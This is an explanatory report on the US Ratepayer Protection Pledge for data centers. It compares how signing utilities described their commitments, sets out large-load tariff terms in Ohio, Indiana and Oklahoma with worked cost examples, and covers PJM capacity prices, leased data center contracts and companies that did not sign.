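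Other accounts of the expansion described a much smaller role for utilities. The White House announced the same day that data center operators would fund the generation and infrastructure they need, and mentioned no duty for utilities. EEI said technology companies had committed in March to pay their fair share. The Minnesota Rural Electric Association, which signed, attributed all five commitments to developers and technology companies. By these accounts, a utility that signed did little more than endorse a promise made by other companies.

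The addendum falls between the two. Its signers promise to "implement" the principles, not just approve of them, but only as far as their positions allow. Carolina Journal's *Duke Energy signs pledge to shield ratepayers from data center costs* probably came closest to describing this accurately when it said Duke promised to support measures meant to keep these costs off households and small businesses.

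### How the signers described their promise

Utilities and their associations described signing in very similar ways. The table draws mainly on the White House collection of statements. It also uses the Edison Electric Institute for Southern Company, EKPC (2026) for East Kentucky Power Cooperative, KSCB News for Tri-County Electric Cooperative in Oklahoma, and Glasgow News 1's *Tennessee Valley Authority signs Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) for TVA's rate review.

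| Signer | How it described signing | Protection in place or under way |
|---|---|---|
| AEP | "reinforcing our commitment" | None named in its statement |
| Indiana Michigan Power | "reaffirming the approach it is already taking" | None named in its statement |
| PPL | "consistent with our approach" | Tariffs approved by regulators |
| OG&E | "reaffirming our commitment" | A large-load tariff it had proposed |
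| Southern Company | "aligns with how we view and how we work with data centers" | Base rate freezes in Georgia and Alabama |
| TVA | "strengthening our commitment" | A review of large-load rates, begun in February |
| American Public Power Association | "aligns with our position" | Large-load rates that many members had adopted or were developing |
| East Kentucky Power Cooperative | "consistent with EKPC's principles" | A data center tariff |
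| Tri-County Electric Cooperative | "reaffirming the principles" it had followed for years | None named in its statement |

There is good evidence that such protections were already common. In July, the Edison Electric Institute counted 24 states with "fair share agreements", its term for arrangements under which data centers pay for the infrastructure they need, and six more with decisions pending. Latitude Media counted 25 utilities that had adopted or proposed large-load tariffs, including subsidiaries of AEP, NextEra, Duke and Southern, and found that the pledge largely reflects the same ideas. But neither count establishes that a particular household is protected. A tariff that AEP uses in one state does not protect its customers in another, and a proposed tariff does not protect anyone yet.

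The same promise therefore means different things from different signers. PPL already had tariffs that regulators had approved and could enforce, so signing added little for the customers those tariffs covered. OG&E was still waiting for a decision on its proposal. North Arkansas Electric Cooperative's *NAEC pledges to prevent data centers from impacting members* (2026) reports that the cooperative has no data centers in its territory. Its promise requires no action today, but its members could remind the board of it if a developer arrives.

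### Did any signer announce something new?

TVA has the best claim to have acted on the pledge. Its board approved a new data center rate on August 20, four weeks after the White House event. TVA presented the rate as reaffirming the dedication to affordability it had shown by signing. New and expanding data centers that use more than five megawatts will also pay a "capacity commitment charge", according to Alabama Daily News. The charge covers the cost of additional capacity that the rate alone does not. TVA could move quickly because its own board sets its rates.

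However, TVA had planned a change before Trump announced the pledge on February 24. Axios' *TVA pledges to tackle "electric rate fairness" as data center demand surges* (2026) reported on February 9 that Don Moul, then TVA's chief executive, had said the board would consider how to keep data centers from pushing up other customers' rates. Signing the pledge may have sped up the board's decision, but nothing TVA has published shows that it did.

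It was also hard for outsiders to judge how much protection the new rate gives. In *TVA's Data Center Rate Talk is Cheap Until it Isn't*, the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group, complained that the public had seen only "some words on a slide" and called on TVA to release the rate schedule and the cost study behind it. The group also argued that the pledge does not stop a signer from "doing whatever they would have done anyway".

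Duke announced its signature together with its own framework, Customer Protection Plus. Under the framework, Duke studies each new data center's effect on the grid before connecting it and relies on long-term contracts to protect other customers. Carolina Journal reported that these contracts "can include" connection costs paid by the data center, upfront financial security, charges for ending the contract early, and cuts in supply during emergencies. These terms are useful, but the wording does not commit Duke to including them in every contract.

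The framework also seems largely to restate existing practice. Utility Dive reported that Duke's chief executive, Harry Sideris, described it on an earnings call as reinforcing a requirement that large users pay the cost of serving them. Sideris added that Duke was considering rates that would list customers' savings from data center contracts on their bills. That would be new and would give households a figure to question, but Duke had not committed to it.

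None of the other statements in the table contains a new rate, a filing date or a promise to publish contracts. The signatures still have some value. SAFE, an energy security group in Washington, welcomed them, saying that ratepayer protection works only if the parties who shape rates are committed to it, and urged the signers to follow through. Officials can also cite a public promise, and Perkins Coie expected the March pledge to become a benchmark in proceedings over who pays, even for companies that had not signed.

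Jackson used Duke's signature in this way within hours, asking the company to make the same promise to the state's Utilities Commission "in writing, where it can be enforced". Duke had agreed with other parties earlier that week to a fast-track process for considering large-load tariffs in one of its two North Carolina territories, but that agreement came out of a rate case. When BPR asked about Jackson's demand, Duke spokesman Jeffrey Brooks said the company was discussing tariffs (*Attorney General calls on Duke Energy to commit to data center protections*, 2026). He added that data centers would cover their costs and help keep other customers' rates down "regardless of whether a large load tariff is established or not".

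## How can a utility keep a data center's costs off other customers' bills?

A utility's main tool is a large-load tariff. A well-designed one makes a data center pay for the equipment the utility builds to serve it, even if the data center uses less power than it asked for or closes early. This works for costs the utility can trace to a particular customer, such as a new substation, but does much less about costs that reach households through regional markets.

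### How the tools work

Suppose a developer asks a utility for 500 megawatts (MW) for a data center, about as much power as 400,000 homes use on average. The utility can put data centers in a separate rate class, so that a commission can add up the cost of serving them and charge it to them alone. If they shared a class with factories, the factories would have to cover part of any costs the data centers left unpaid. Ohio's utility commission justified a separate class by citing "systematic, data center industry-wide risks", in an order quoted by EPRI, an electricity research institute. The commission probably meant that a fall in demand for AI could empty many data centers at once, whereas a steel mill and a car plant rarely close in the same year.

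The utility can require the developer to pay for the connection works, such as the substation and the line to the site, before construction starts. If the developer then cancels, the utility already has the money. Investor-owned utilities normally earn no return on equipment that a customer has paid for, so they give up some profit by requiring this payment.

A single customer rarely pays upfront for a power plant or a major transmission line, because these are expensive and usually serve other customers too. The utility pays for them and recovers the money over decades through monthly bills. Part of a large customer's bill depends on its peak demand, which Indiana Michigan Power measures over the 15 minutes of highest use each month. A minimum demand charge sets a lower limit on that part of the bill. If the minimum is 80% of reserved capacity, a data center that has reserved 500 MW pays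 for at least 400 MW every month, even if it uses less.

The floor lasts as long as the contract. Many contracts start with a "ramp", a few years in which the reserved capacity rises in steps as the developer fills the building with computers. A data center that leaves before the contract ends owes an exit fee, often a few years' worth of minimum charges. Kentucky Power, an AEP subsidiary that signed the pledge, proposed strict terms in 2024. A data center that closed for good would pay five years of minimum bills at once, and one that wanted less capacity would have to give five years' notice, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission.

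Developers often create a separate company for each project, and a utility may be unable to collect an exit fee if that company has no money. Utilities therefore ask for collateral, such as cash, a bank's letter of credit or a guarantee from a richer parent company.

A data center can also bring its own supply. An order from the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (2026) describes a contract under which Google would transfer generating capacity to Indiana Michigan Power, the utility that serves Google's Fort Wayne data center. Each megawatt from Google is one the utility does not have to buy or build to meet the capacity requirement of PJM, the regional grid operator, but the rest of the region benefits only if the capacity is new.

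### Three signers' terms

The table compares tariffs from three signers. The AEP Ohio terms come from AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, the law firm Vorys and Power Magazine. The Indiana terms come from Utility Dive and the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indiana ratepayer advocates hail ‘landmark’ settlement with data centers, utility company*. The OG&E terms come from Oklahoma Business Voice's *OG&E proposes large-load tariff aimed at protecting existing customers* (2026) and KGOU's *OG&E proposes new data center agreement intended to prevent residential utility cost* (2026).

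| | AEP Ohio | Indiana Michigan Power | OG&E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Approved July 9, 2025 | Approved February 2025 | Proposed June 17, 2026 |
| Size threshold | More than 25 MW | 70 MW at one site, or 150 MW across a company's sites | 75 MW |
| Minimum charge | Up to 85% of reserved capacity | 80% of reserved capacity | Estimated use, whether used or not |
| Contract length | At least 8 years, after a ramp of up to 4 | 12 years, plus a ramp of up to 5 | 15 years, with a ramp of up to 5 |
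| Early exit | After the ramp and five more years, for three years' minimum charges | After five years, with 42 months' notice and a fee | Fees for leaving or reducing capacity |

AEP Ohio's minimum rises with the size of the data center. A site that reserves just over 25 MW pays for at least 60% of its capacity. The minimum is 72.5% at 50 MW and reaches its 85% ceiling at about 117 MW. It was previously 65%, so it rose most for the largest sites. AEP Ohio reissued this part of its tariff book on August 28, 2026, so some details may have changed since the commission approved them (AEP Ohio, 2026).

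The Ohio terms were contested. AEP Ohio had stopped connecting new data centers, and in May 2024 it asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) for the new tariff. Two rival settlements followed in October 2024 (PUCO, 2025). Google, Microsoft, Amazon's data center business and others backed one of them. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) argues that this settlement would have shifted more costs onto households. The commission adopted the other, between AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the Consumers' Counsel, Walmart and two other groups. When Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the pledge in March 2026, they agreed to pay for everything built for them whether they use it or not, which is stricter than the tariff they had opposed.

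AEP Ohio delivers power but leaves generation to competing companies, so its minimum charge mainly covers the cost of wires. If a data center in its territory uses less power than expected, the owner of any power plant built to supply it normally bears the loss. Indiana Michigan Power owns power plants, so if a data center it serves sits idle, its other customers could end up paying for generation as well as wires.

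Indiana Michigan Power expected its peak load in Indiana to grow from 2,800 MW to more than 7,000 MW by 2030. In July 2024 it asked for 20-year contracts with customers above 150 MW. After negotiating with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and consumer groups, it settled for a 12-year minimum that also covers smaller sites. The previous minimum was two years. According to Indiana Michigan Power (2025), the commission added the condition that it must approve any agreement between the utility and a data center to cut the reserved capacity by more than 20%. Otherwise, the two could have undone much of the protection for other customers without review.

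OG&E's proposal, as written, is the most generous to households. Data centers would pay all of their connection costs upfront, including transmission and distribution. They would also pay a monthly fee that OG&E expects to raise $25 million to $30 million a year, which the utility would ask to use for credits on residential bills. A separate charge would compensate households if the commission found that large customers had harmed them. The review was likely to take about six months, with a decision around the end of 2026. In November 2025, eight months before the pledge, KGOU (2025) reported that an Oklahoma commissioner had proposed an order giving OG&E until July 2026 to draft such a tariff.

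### What a minimum charge is worth

The numbers in this example are invented. A utility spends $600 million on plants and lines for a data center that has reserved 500 MW. The utility must collect $66 million a year, or $132,000 per reserved MW, to recover that investment, pay for taxes and upkeep, and give investors a return. The data center uses only 200 MW. The utility's one million other customers cover whatever the data center does not pay.

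| How the utility bills the data center | MW billed | Data center pays per year | Left for others | Cost to each other customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For what it uses | 200 | $26.4 million | $39.6 million | $39.60 |
| With an 85% minimum | 425 | $56.1 million | $9.9 million | $9.90 |
| For everything it reserved | 500 | $66 million | Nothing | $0 |

With an 85% minimum like AEP Ohio's, each of the other customers would still pay $9.90 a year that they would not owe if the data center kept the pledge in full. There is a case for setting the minimum at 85%, because a utility may be able to sell some of the unused capacity and many data centers never draw all the power they reserve, but the pledge makes no allowance for this.

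The example also assumes that the utility charges $132,000 per MW, the full cost of the new equipment. A utility might instead charge an average price that includes older, cheaper plants. If that average were $100,000, other customers would have to cover $16 million a year even if the data center paid for all 500 MW. That is more than the $9.9 million they would cover if the data center paid the full price but only for the 85% minimum.

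The price per megawatt can therefore matter more than the minimum percentage, and commissions often postpone deciding it. The Indiana settlement deferred questions of cost allocation to future cases. According to the National Law Review, Michigan's commission also left them open when it approved a data center tariff for Consumers Energy, another signer. A household in either state cannot tell from the tariff alone whether data centers will cover their full cost.

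### Plants that outlast the contract, or come before it

Power plants and transmission lines last much longer than the contracts in these tariffs. If the utility in the example recovers its $600 million in equal parts over 40 years, $420 million is still unpaid when a 12-year contract ends. If the data center leaves then, it owes no exit fee. Unless another large customer takes its place, the remaining cost comes to $420 for each of the other customers, before any return to investors.

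An exit fee covers only part of the loss if the data center leaves early. Under AEP Ohio's terms, a data center with a four-year ramp could leave after nine years by paying three years of minimum charges. In the example, that fee would cover about $168 million of the $465 million still unpaid. AEP Ohio has to propose a way to return exit fees to its retail customers, which would reduce their bills.

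A utility could reduce this risk by recovering the cost faster, while the data center is still under contract. In Indiana, the utility NIPSCO and an affiliated generating company asked for approval of depreciation rates for the plants and lines they would build for a single data center (Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission, 2026). The affiliate would sell the power to NIPSCO, an arrangement that could also help keep the cost of the plants out of household bills.

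Customers can also start paying before a data center opens, because some states let a utility charge for a plant while it is under construction. A 2025 Oklahoma law requires the state's commission to approve such charges for certain projects. AARP, which represents older Americans, and a group of industrial customers have joined an appeal arguing that the law is unconstitutional, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives (2026). The appeal concerns $1.3 billion of new capacity for Public Service Company of Oklahoma, an AEP subsidiary on the list of signers. State representative Tom Gann, who brought the appeal, said the utility intends the capacity for several large customers, including proposed data centers.

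The commission's staff raised a similar objection to the utility's plan for new gas generators. Its witness testified that the plan "requires residential ratepayers to pay for resource additions to serve these well-capitalized customers", according to OK Energy Today's *Higher PSO rates at stake* (2026). The witness also warned that the forecast demand might never arrive, because the utility had counted large customers that had signed only preliminary agreements.

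### PJM's capacity prices

On July 14, 2026, nine days before Trump announced the new signers, PJM published the results of its latest capacity auction. The price was $325 per MW per day, the maximum that federal regulators allowed. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) shows that this was 2.5% below the previous auction's price but about 11 times the price for 2024–25.

| Delivery year, June to May | Price per MW per day | Total value |
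|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025–26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026–27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028–29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion |

For a household that needs 2 kilowatts at the peak, capacity costs about $237 a year at the 2028–29 price, compared with $21 at the 2024–25 price, if its supplier buys all of its capacity at auction. Many suppliers do not, and PJM (2026) cautions that the auction's total value overstates what customers pay, because some suppliers own plants or have separate contracts. Without the cap, the price would have been much higher, at about $555 per megawatt-day in most of the region, for a total of $29.7 billion, according to PJM's simulation.

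Joe Bowring, who heads the independent monitor of PJM's markets, attributed $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion to data centers. *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM* (Egan, 2026) quotes him as saying, "This is a cost being imposed on all customers in the PJM footprint." BTW Media reported his estimate for the last four auctions as $29.4 billion, or 46% of their total value. These figures measure the extra money going to power plants. Data centers pay part of it through their own bills, so other customers pay less than the full amounts. PJM declined to comment on the $6.3 billion estimate.

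A large-load tariff cannot undo this effect, because a data center's neighbors pay the higher price too. New supply would help, but the July auction secured only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades, and the region fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability target. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) suggests that investors find new plants unappealing despite the high prices partly because they do not know how fast data centers will grow or how PJM will change its rules.

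PJM plans to charge the cost of some new capacity to the customers that need it. Federal regulators approved only part of its first plan because they were concerned about how it divided the costs, according to Howland's *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’ as country’s largest grid operator delays power* (2026). *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) describes the version PJM filed on October 29. PJM would hold a special procurement in March 2027, sign contracts of up to 15 years and divide the cost among zones according to how much their large loads are growing.

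However, PJM would bill the companies that supply electricity in each zone, and those companies could still spread the cost over all of their customers. PJM acknowledged that the plan's success depends on states protecting retail customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). A utility in the region could act on the pledge now by asking its commission for a rate that passes these charges to data centers alone.

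Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said PJM might buy as little as 630 MW in its backstop procurement, down from a target of 6,800 MW, after utilities lowered their forecasts of large loads (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). A change that large within a few months gives utilities good reason to require minimum charges and collateral before they build.

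### Shared lines and fuel

A tariff does little about transmission upgrades when utilities in several states share the cost. A household can help pay for a line that PJM needs mainly because of data centers in another state, where its own utility has no say over the tariff. Transmission made up 22% of PJM's wholesale costs in 2025, more than capacity did, according to Utility Dive. Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, reported that ratepayer advocates from five states told federal regulators on July 17 that their latest order on large loads in PJM did not address who should pay for shared upgrades.

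Fuel costs spread even more widely, because data centers that run on gas power add to the demand for natural gas, and utilities generally pass fuel costs on to all their customers. A rise of $1 per million British thermal units in the price of gas adds about 0.7 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour from an efficient gas plant. A household that gets 5,000 kilowatt-hours a year from such plants would pay about $35 more a year. Perkins Coie pointed out that the pledge does not address competition for gas, copper or gas turbines. A utility replacing an old plant may therefore pay more for a turbine, even if the new plant has nothing to do with data centers.

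### What utilities gain from building

If shareholders put up half of the $600 million in the example and the commission allows them a 10% return, they earn $30 million in the first year. That return gives an investor-owned utility a reason to favor high demand forecasts and large projects. Minimum charges do not remove that incentive and may strengthen it, because they make the income from a new project more certain.

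The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) makes this argument about AEP. It reports that the company told investors its contract minimums were helping to raise revenue, and that the association's own expert had testified that the Ohio tariff could "create several billion dollars in new costs to customers". The association took a side in the case, since its energy group backed the settlement that the commission rejected. A working tariff should also raise revenue from data centers. This becomes a problem for households if the utility uses the assured income to justify equipment that nobody needs.

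Commissions can limit the incentive by lowering the allowed return. Maryland's consumer advocate has argued for cutting the return of Pepco, whose parent company, Exelon, signed the pledge. In *Utility profits in the crosshairs amid affordability concerns*, Trabish (2026) called the case closely watched. A lower return would reduce bills whether or not data centers came, but the pledge does not mention lowering returns.

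### Special contracts

Some data centers negotiate special contracts, which may be better or worse for other customers than a tariff's standard terms. In late April, before it proposed its tariff, OG&E finalized a contract with Google, which is building three data centers in the utility's territory. OG&E called the agreement "a model for future data center partnerships" and said Google would pay its share of the generation its data centers need. But the contract does not include the monthly fee that would fund credits for households, and the proposed tariff would apply only to new customers or large expansions. When OG&E filed the proposal, it said the tariff would not immediately affect any company.

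Outsiders can compare these two arrangements because OG&E disclosed the difference. The parties often prevent such comparisons by keeping the price or even the customer's name confidential. The title of the NIPSCO case in Indiana, for example, identifies the customer only as "Data Center Customer #1". To judge whether a data center covers its costs, an analyst needs to know what the utility built, how much capacity the customer reserved and what it pays for each megawatt. In the invented example, someone who knew only that the data center paid $26.4 million a year could not tell whether it was paying the full cost of a 200 MW project or 40% of the cost of a 500 MW one.

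Commission staff and consumer advocates can often read the confidential terms if they agree not to disclose them. That gives households some protection, but they have to trust that someone checked. A utility could offer better evidence by publishing the total cost of serving its data centers and the total revenue from them. If it had several data center customers, these totals would not reveal any single customer's price.

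### Do large customers lower everyone else's bills?

Utilities argue that data centers can more than cover their own costs by paying part of the fixed cost of existing plants and wires. Indiana Michigan Power expects its large customers to make energy more affordable for everyone over time, and OG&E says its current customers will benefit from the agreement with Google.

The argument is sound where a utility has capacity to spare, or where it charges the data center more than the new equipment costs. If the data center in the example paid for all 500 MW at $150,000 each, it would pay $75 million a year toward costs of $66 million, and the extra $9 million would take $9 a year off each of the other customers' bills. At $100,000 per MW, the same data center would add $16 a year to each bill. Indiana Michigan Power cannot rely much on spare capacity, because it expects its peak load in the state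 to more than double. Its other customers will benefit only if data centers pay more than the new supply costs, and the 2025 settlement left that question for later cases.

Unlike most utilities, OG&E has estimated the benefit, at $25 million to $30 million a year. Households would receive that money only if the commission approved the fee and then approved the credits in a later rate case, and if data centers large enough to pay the fee signed up under the tariff.

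## How do the utilities' promises depend on the data center companies?

A utility can keep data center costs off other customers' bills only if another company pays those costs. Seven technology companies promised in March to pay them, but a utility can bill only the customer that signed its electricity contract. That customer may be a developer or a subsidiary that exists for a single site.

In the simplest case, a technology company owns its data center, signs the electricity contract and pays the utility. A leased data center needs at least two contracts. The tenant owes the developer rent under the lease, and either the tenant or the developer signs the electricity contract and owes the utility. The tenant may also rent its computers to an AI company, which has no contract with the developer or the utility.

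### A leased data center in Michigan

A $16 billion campus in Saline Township, near Ann Arbor, involves all of these parties. The developer, Related Digital, is building it for Oracle and its customer OpenAI, according to ENR's *Oracle's $16B Michigan Data Center Secures Financing as Power Contracts Face Appeals*. DTE Electric's *Application for Ex Parte Approval of Special Contracts for Electric Service* (2025) identifies the electricity customer as Green Chile Ventures, an Oracle subsidiary that plans to lease and operate the site. At full size, the campus would need 1,383 MW, about 13% of DTE Electric's projected 2026 peak demand.

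| Party | Role | On the White House list in November? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oracle's customer | Yes, since March |
| Oracle | Guarantees its subsidiary's payments | Yes, since March |
| Green Chile Ventures | Leases the site and buys the electricity | Only through its parent, Oracle |
| Related Digital | Develops the campus | No |
| DTE Electric | Supplies the electricity and sends the bill | Only through its parent, DTE Energy |

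If OpenAI decided it no longer needed the campus, DTE would bill Green Chile, which has to pay for at least 80% of its contracted capacity until February 2045. OpenAI promised in March to pay for power and infrastructure built for its data centers even if it does not use them, but it is not a party to the electricity contracts. Whether OpenAI would reimburse Oracle depends on the contract between those two companies.

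Green Chile could also end the electricity contract early. If it left during the first ten years at full capacity, it would owe the minimum charges for the rest of those ten years or for two years, whichever is longer. After that, it would owe only two years of charges. If the campus reaches full capacity in December 2027 as planned, Green Chile could leave in January 2038, with seven years left on the contract, and pay for only two.

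Oracle's guarantee matters more than its signature on the pledge because DTE can enforce the guarantee, but the guarantee's value depends on Oracle's finances. Planet Detroit (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that two rating agencies had moved closer to classifying Oracle's bonds as junk. DTE can require a letter of credit if Oracle's rating makes one necessary, but the exact terms are confidential. A DTE spokesperson declined to explain to ENR the protections in the accompanying battery contract.

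The state imposed the strongest protection. The Michigan Public Service Commission approved DTE's contracts on the condition that DTE bear any costs of serving the campus that it cannot recover from Green Chile (*MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center*, 2025). The commission later listed this condition among the protections DTE had agreed to (Michigan Public Service Commission, 2026). The condition goes further than the pledge, which does not require a utility's shareholders to cover a data center's unpaid costs.

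The commission approved the contracts without a contested hearing, in which other parties could have demanded documents and questioned witnesses. In August, the Michigan Attorney General (2026) asked the state's Court of Appeals to throw out the approval and order such a hearing. ENR reported that a successful appeal could force DTE to disclose some of the confidential terms.

Related Digital's absence from the list makes little difference to DTE's other customers, because the developer does not hold the contract to buy the electricity.

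### When the developer holds the contract

Applied Digital, a developer that has signed the pledge, buys the electricity for its campus in Ellendale, North Dakota. It leases buildings there to CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. The North Dakota Public Service Commission approved a contract between an Applied Digital subsidiary and Montana-Dakota Utilities for an initial five years (*Electric Service Agreement-Applied Digital Approval*, 2024). CoreWeave and the utility's parent company, MDU Resources, are also on the November list.

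CoreWeave's money reaches the utility through its landlord, a subsidiary of Applied Digital. Applied Digital (2026) reported in April that CoreWeave had guaranteed the lease payments of its own subsidiary, the tenant, and had posted a $50 million letter of credit for one lease. These arrangements protect Applied Digital and its lenders. If CoreWeave stopped paying rent, Applied Digital could draw on them, but Applied Digital's subsidiary would still owe the utility for electricity.

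Here, too, the firmest protection for households came from the commission. Its order keeps the cost of serving Applied Digital out of the calculations that divide the utility's costs among its states. If Applied Digital leaves, the utility may not charge other customers for removing its equipment. The utility must also return to its North Dakota customers 70% of a transaction charge on Applied Digital's bill. These terms were in place almost two years before the first companies signed the pledge.

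Outsiders often cannot tell which company is leasing a data center. Applied Digital (2026) announced in July that it had leased 210 MW at a campus in an unnamed southern state to a "high investment-grade hyperscaler", meaning a financially strong company that runs very large computing operations. The tenant has probably signed the pledge, since Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all fit that description and signed in March. But households near the campus cannot hold the tenant to its promise if they do not know which company it is.

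A utility can close this gap by requiring a financially stronger company to also sign the electricity contract. When Ohio's commission approved AEP Ohio's data center tariff in 2025, it let a data center's financial sponsor provide the required collateral only if the sponsor also signed the contract, Utility Dive reported. Signing gives the sponsor a legal obligation to the utility.

### Technology companies and developers on the list

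The White House web page labels both Amazon and a small property developer "Data Center", but their businesses are quite different, as the examples from the November list below show.

| Type of company | Examples | Who typically uses the power |
|---|---|---|
| March signers | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI | The companies themselves and their cloud customers |
| Landlords with many tenants in a building | Equinix, Digital Realty, CoreSite, Cologix | Businesses that keep their own computers there |
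| Developers of large sites for a few tenants | Vantage, QTS, Aligned, Compass, EdgeCore | Mostly large technology companies |
| Companies that rent out AI computing | CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda, Nebius | AI companies and other businesses |
| Companies with roots in Bitcoin mining | Core Scientific, CleanSpark, Bitdeer | Their own mining machines or AI tenants |
| Property investors | Prologis, TA Realty | Tenants |

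Boak and Daly named Equinix, Digital Realty and Prologis among the developers that had signed by July 23. Crusoe was on the list by November but may have joined after July 23.

The pledge's wording suits the March signers best, because they can buy a power plant's output or pay for a substation. A developer can do the same, but it normally needs to recover the cost through rent. If its leases do not allow that, it has to pay out of its profits or try to avoid the cost. Equinix and similar landlords can have many tenants in one building, most of whom will never negotiate with the utility, so the landlord's promise matters far more there than any tenant's.

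When EdgeCore announced that it had signed the pledge, it mentioned more than 300 other signers, which suggests that it joined after July. It described the pledge as a commitment by technology companies, utilities and developers to supply "every kilowatt their facilities need" and cover the full cost of the infrastructure. It did not explain how those companies would divide the cost. EdgeCore said it already funds power lines and generation for its sites, and it announced no new contract terms.

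### Missing AI companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, is the most prominent AI company missing from the list. A week before the March signing, *White House to host Big Tech in pledge* (Renshaw and Kearney, 2026) named it among the companies the White House planned to host. SiliconANGLE (2026) linked its absence from the ceremony to a recent falling-out with Trump. According to Techstrong.it, the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after a dispute with the Pentagon over the use of AI in autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. That may well explain why Anthropic did not sign, since its own promises are similar to those in the pledge.

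Anthropic says it will cover the full cost of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers by paying higher monthly electricity charges. It also says it will work to bring new generation online and, until that generation is running, work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand raises prices, and cover the increase. This is more specific than the pledge, which has no method for compensating customers when a data center raises the market price.

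However, these commitments apply directly only where Anthropic works with partners to develop data centers for its own use. Where it leases capacity in existing data centers, Anthropic is still "exploring further ways" to address its effect on prices. It also uses Amazon's and Google's data centers, where those companies' promises should apply whether or not Anthropic signs. The fact that Anthropic has not signed matters most at sites whose owners have not signed either.

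Apple, which runs its own data centers, is not on the list. IREN and TeraWulf, which moved from Bitcoin mining into AI data centers, are not on it either.

### Signers on opposite sides in Ohio

A developer usually wants a quick connection and a low minimum charge, because it may have to reserve power before it has found tenants. A utility wants a higher minimum charge, because it needs secure revenue to pay for lines it may already have built.

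The AEP Ohio case was partly about this difference. AEP Ohio is now on the White House list. So are Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which all backed the settlement that the commission rejected, Meta through a subsidiary called Sidecat. According to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, which represents households, the rejected settlement had shorter contracts, lower exit fees and lower demand charges. Power Magazine reported that the settlement's supporters wanted more flexibility and fewer terms they considered "arbitrary" and likely to discourage investment.

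The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Google, Amazon and Microsoft, argued that AEP Ohio's version would artificially inflate data centers' costs, according to Utility Dive. A company can agree to pay its own costs and still object to a charge it thinks exceeds them. But households bear the risk if the charge is too low, so the companies' willingness in principle to pay their own costs does not show which version was fairer.

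The four technology companies and the Ohio Manufacturers' Association asked the commission to reconsider. The commission refused, and the association said it would go to the state's supreme court, News From The States reported. The Consumers' Counsel filed a brief with the court defending the tariff on March 24, 2026, according to Scioto Post's *Battle at the Supreme Court* (2026). The four companies had signed the pledge less than three weeks earlier.

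Utilities and data center companies share an interest in fast approval. In Michigan, DTE itself asked for the shorter review, which it considered necessary to develop and finance the project. ENR reported that DTE was discussing another 6 to 7 gigawatts with large technology companies. With that much business at stake, a utility has reason to insist on secure payments but also to avoid driving the customer away.

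### The dispute over California legislation

Matthew Freedman, a staff attorney at The Utility Reform Network (TURN), accused the technology companies that signed the pledge of opposing state efforts "to force them to deliver on their promises". He told Boak and Daly that the industry was fighting California legislation meant to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers. Boak and Daly did not name the bills or the companies that opposed each one, and their story includes no response from the industry.

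In March, CEBA, an association of large energy buyers, had defended the industry in more general terms. Its *A Pledge for Power* said that the seven technology companies had contributed to the cost of running the grid for years. This does not answer Freedman, because a company could have paid its full share in the past and still oppose a law requiring it to keep doing so.

Opposing a bill does not necessarily break the pledge, under which companies agree to negotiate rates voluntarily. The bill might also contain terms a company could reasonably reject, such as charges above the cost of serving that company. But Freedman has a strong point about enforcement, because if a technology company defeats a binding rule, utilities and regulators have to rely more on its willingness to pay.

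### Data centers with their own power plants

Generating power on site can reduce what a data center needs from the utility, but most data centers with their own plants will probably still want a grid connection. They may need it when a generator breaks down, when they use more power than the plant can produce, or when they have surplus power to sell. Trump predicted in July that data centers would have "a lot of electricity left over" for the grid. They would need lines and equipment that can carry that power out of the site.

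Backup service can be expensive to provide even if the data center rarely uses it. Suppose a 300 MW data center runs on its own gas plant except for ten days a year, when the plant is under repair and the utility supplies all its power. The utility still needs lines that can deliver 300 MW. If it recovered the cost of the lines through a charge per kilowatt-hour, the data center would pay less than 3% of what it would pay as a full-time customer. Other customers would have to cover most of the rest.

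A charge based on reserved capacity avoids this, because the data center pays to have the lines available. The rules for on-site generation also caused conflict in Ohio, where the Data Center Coalition called AEP Ohio's version cumbersome. A data center that never connects to the grid would need no backup from the utility, but it also wouldn't help pay for existing lines, and its gas plant would still compete with the utility's plants for fuel.

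A contract for a proposed Applied Digital campus near Center, North Dakota, shows how a utility can use on-site generators in an emergency. Montana-Dakota Utilities (2026) announced that the campus would need 430 MW and that Applied Digital would pay for the energy, whether it came from the market or other supply arrangements. The utility's filing, *Approval of an Electric Service Agreement* (2026), limits how much power the campus may take when the regional grid operator, MISO, declares an emergency. The campus can use its own generators to keep running above that limit. Applied Digital must pay any penalty MISO imposes if the campus fails to reduce its demand.

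In the filing, the utility also asks North Dakota's commission to waive a rule that would make Applied Digital pay for new facilities before construction. Separate agreements cover those costs instead, and the utility says other customers will not have to pay them. But it kept the prices confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether Applied Digital's payments will be enough.

The Michigan campus will rely on batteries that DTE operates, and Green Chile will pay for them over 15 years. The batteries are meant to match the campus's full 1,383 MW, and ENR reported that they reduce the number of emergency generators on site from nearly 600 to 12. The commission also required DTE to cut power to the campus before other customers if a shortage forces it to disconnect anyone.

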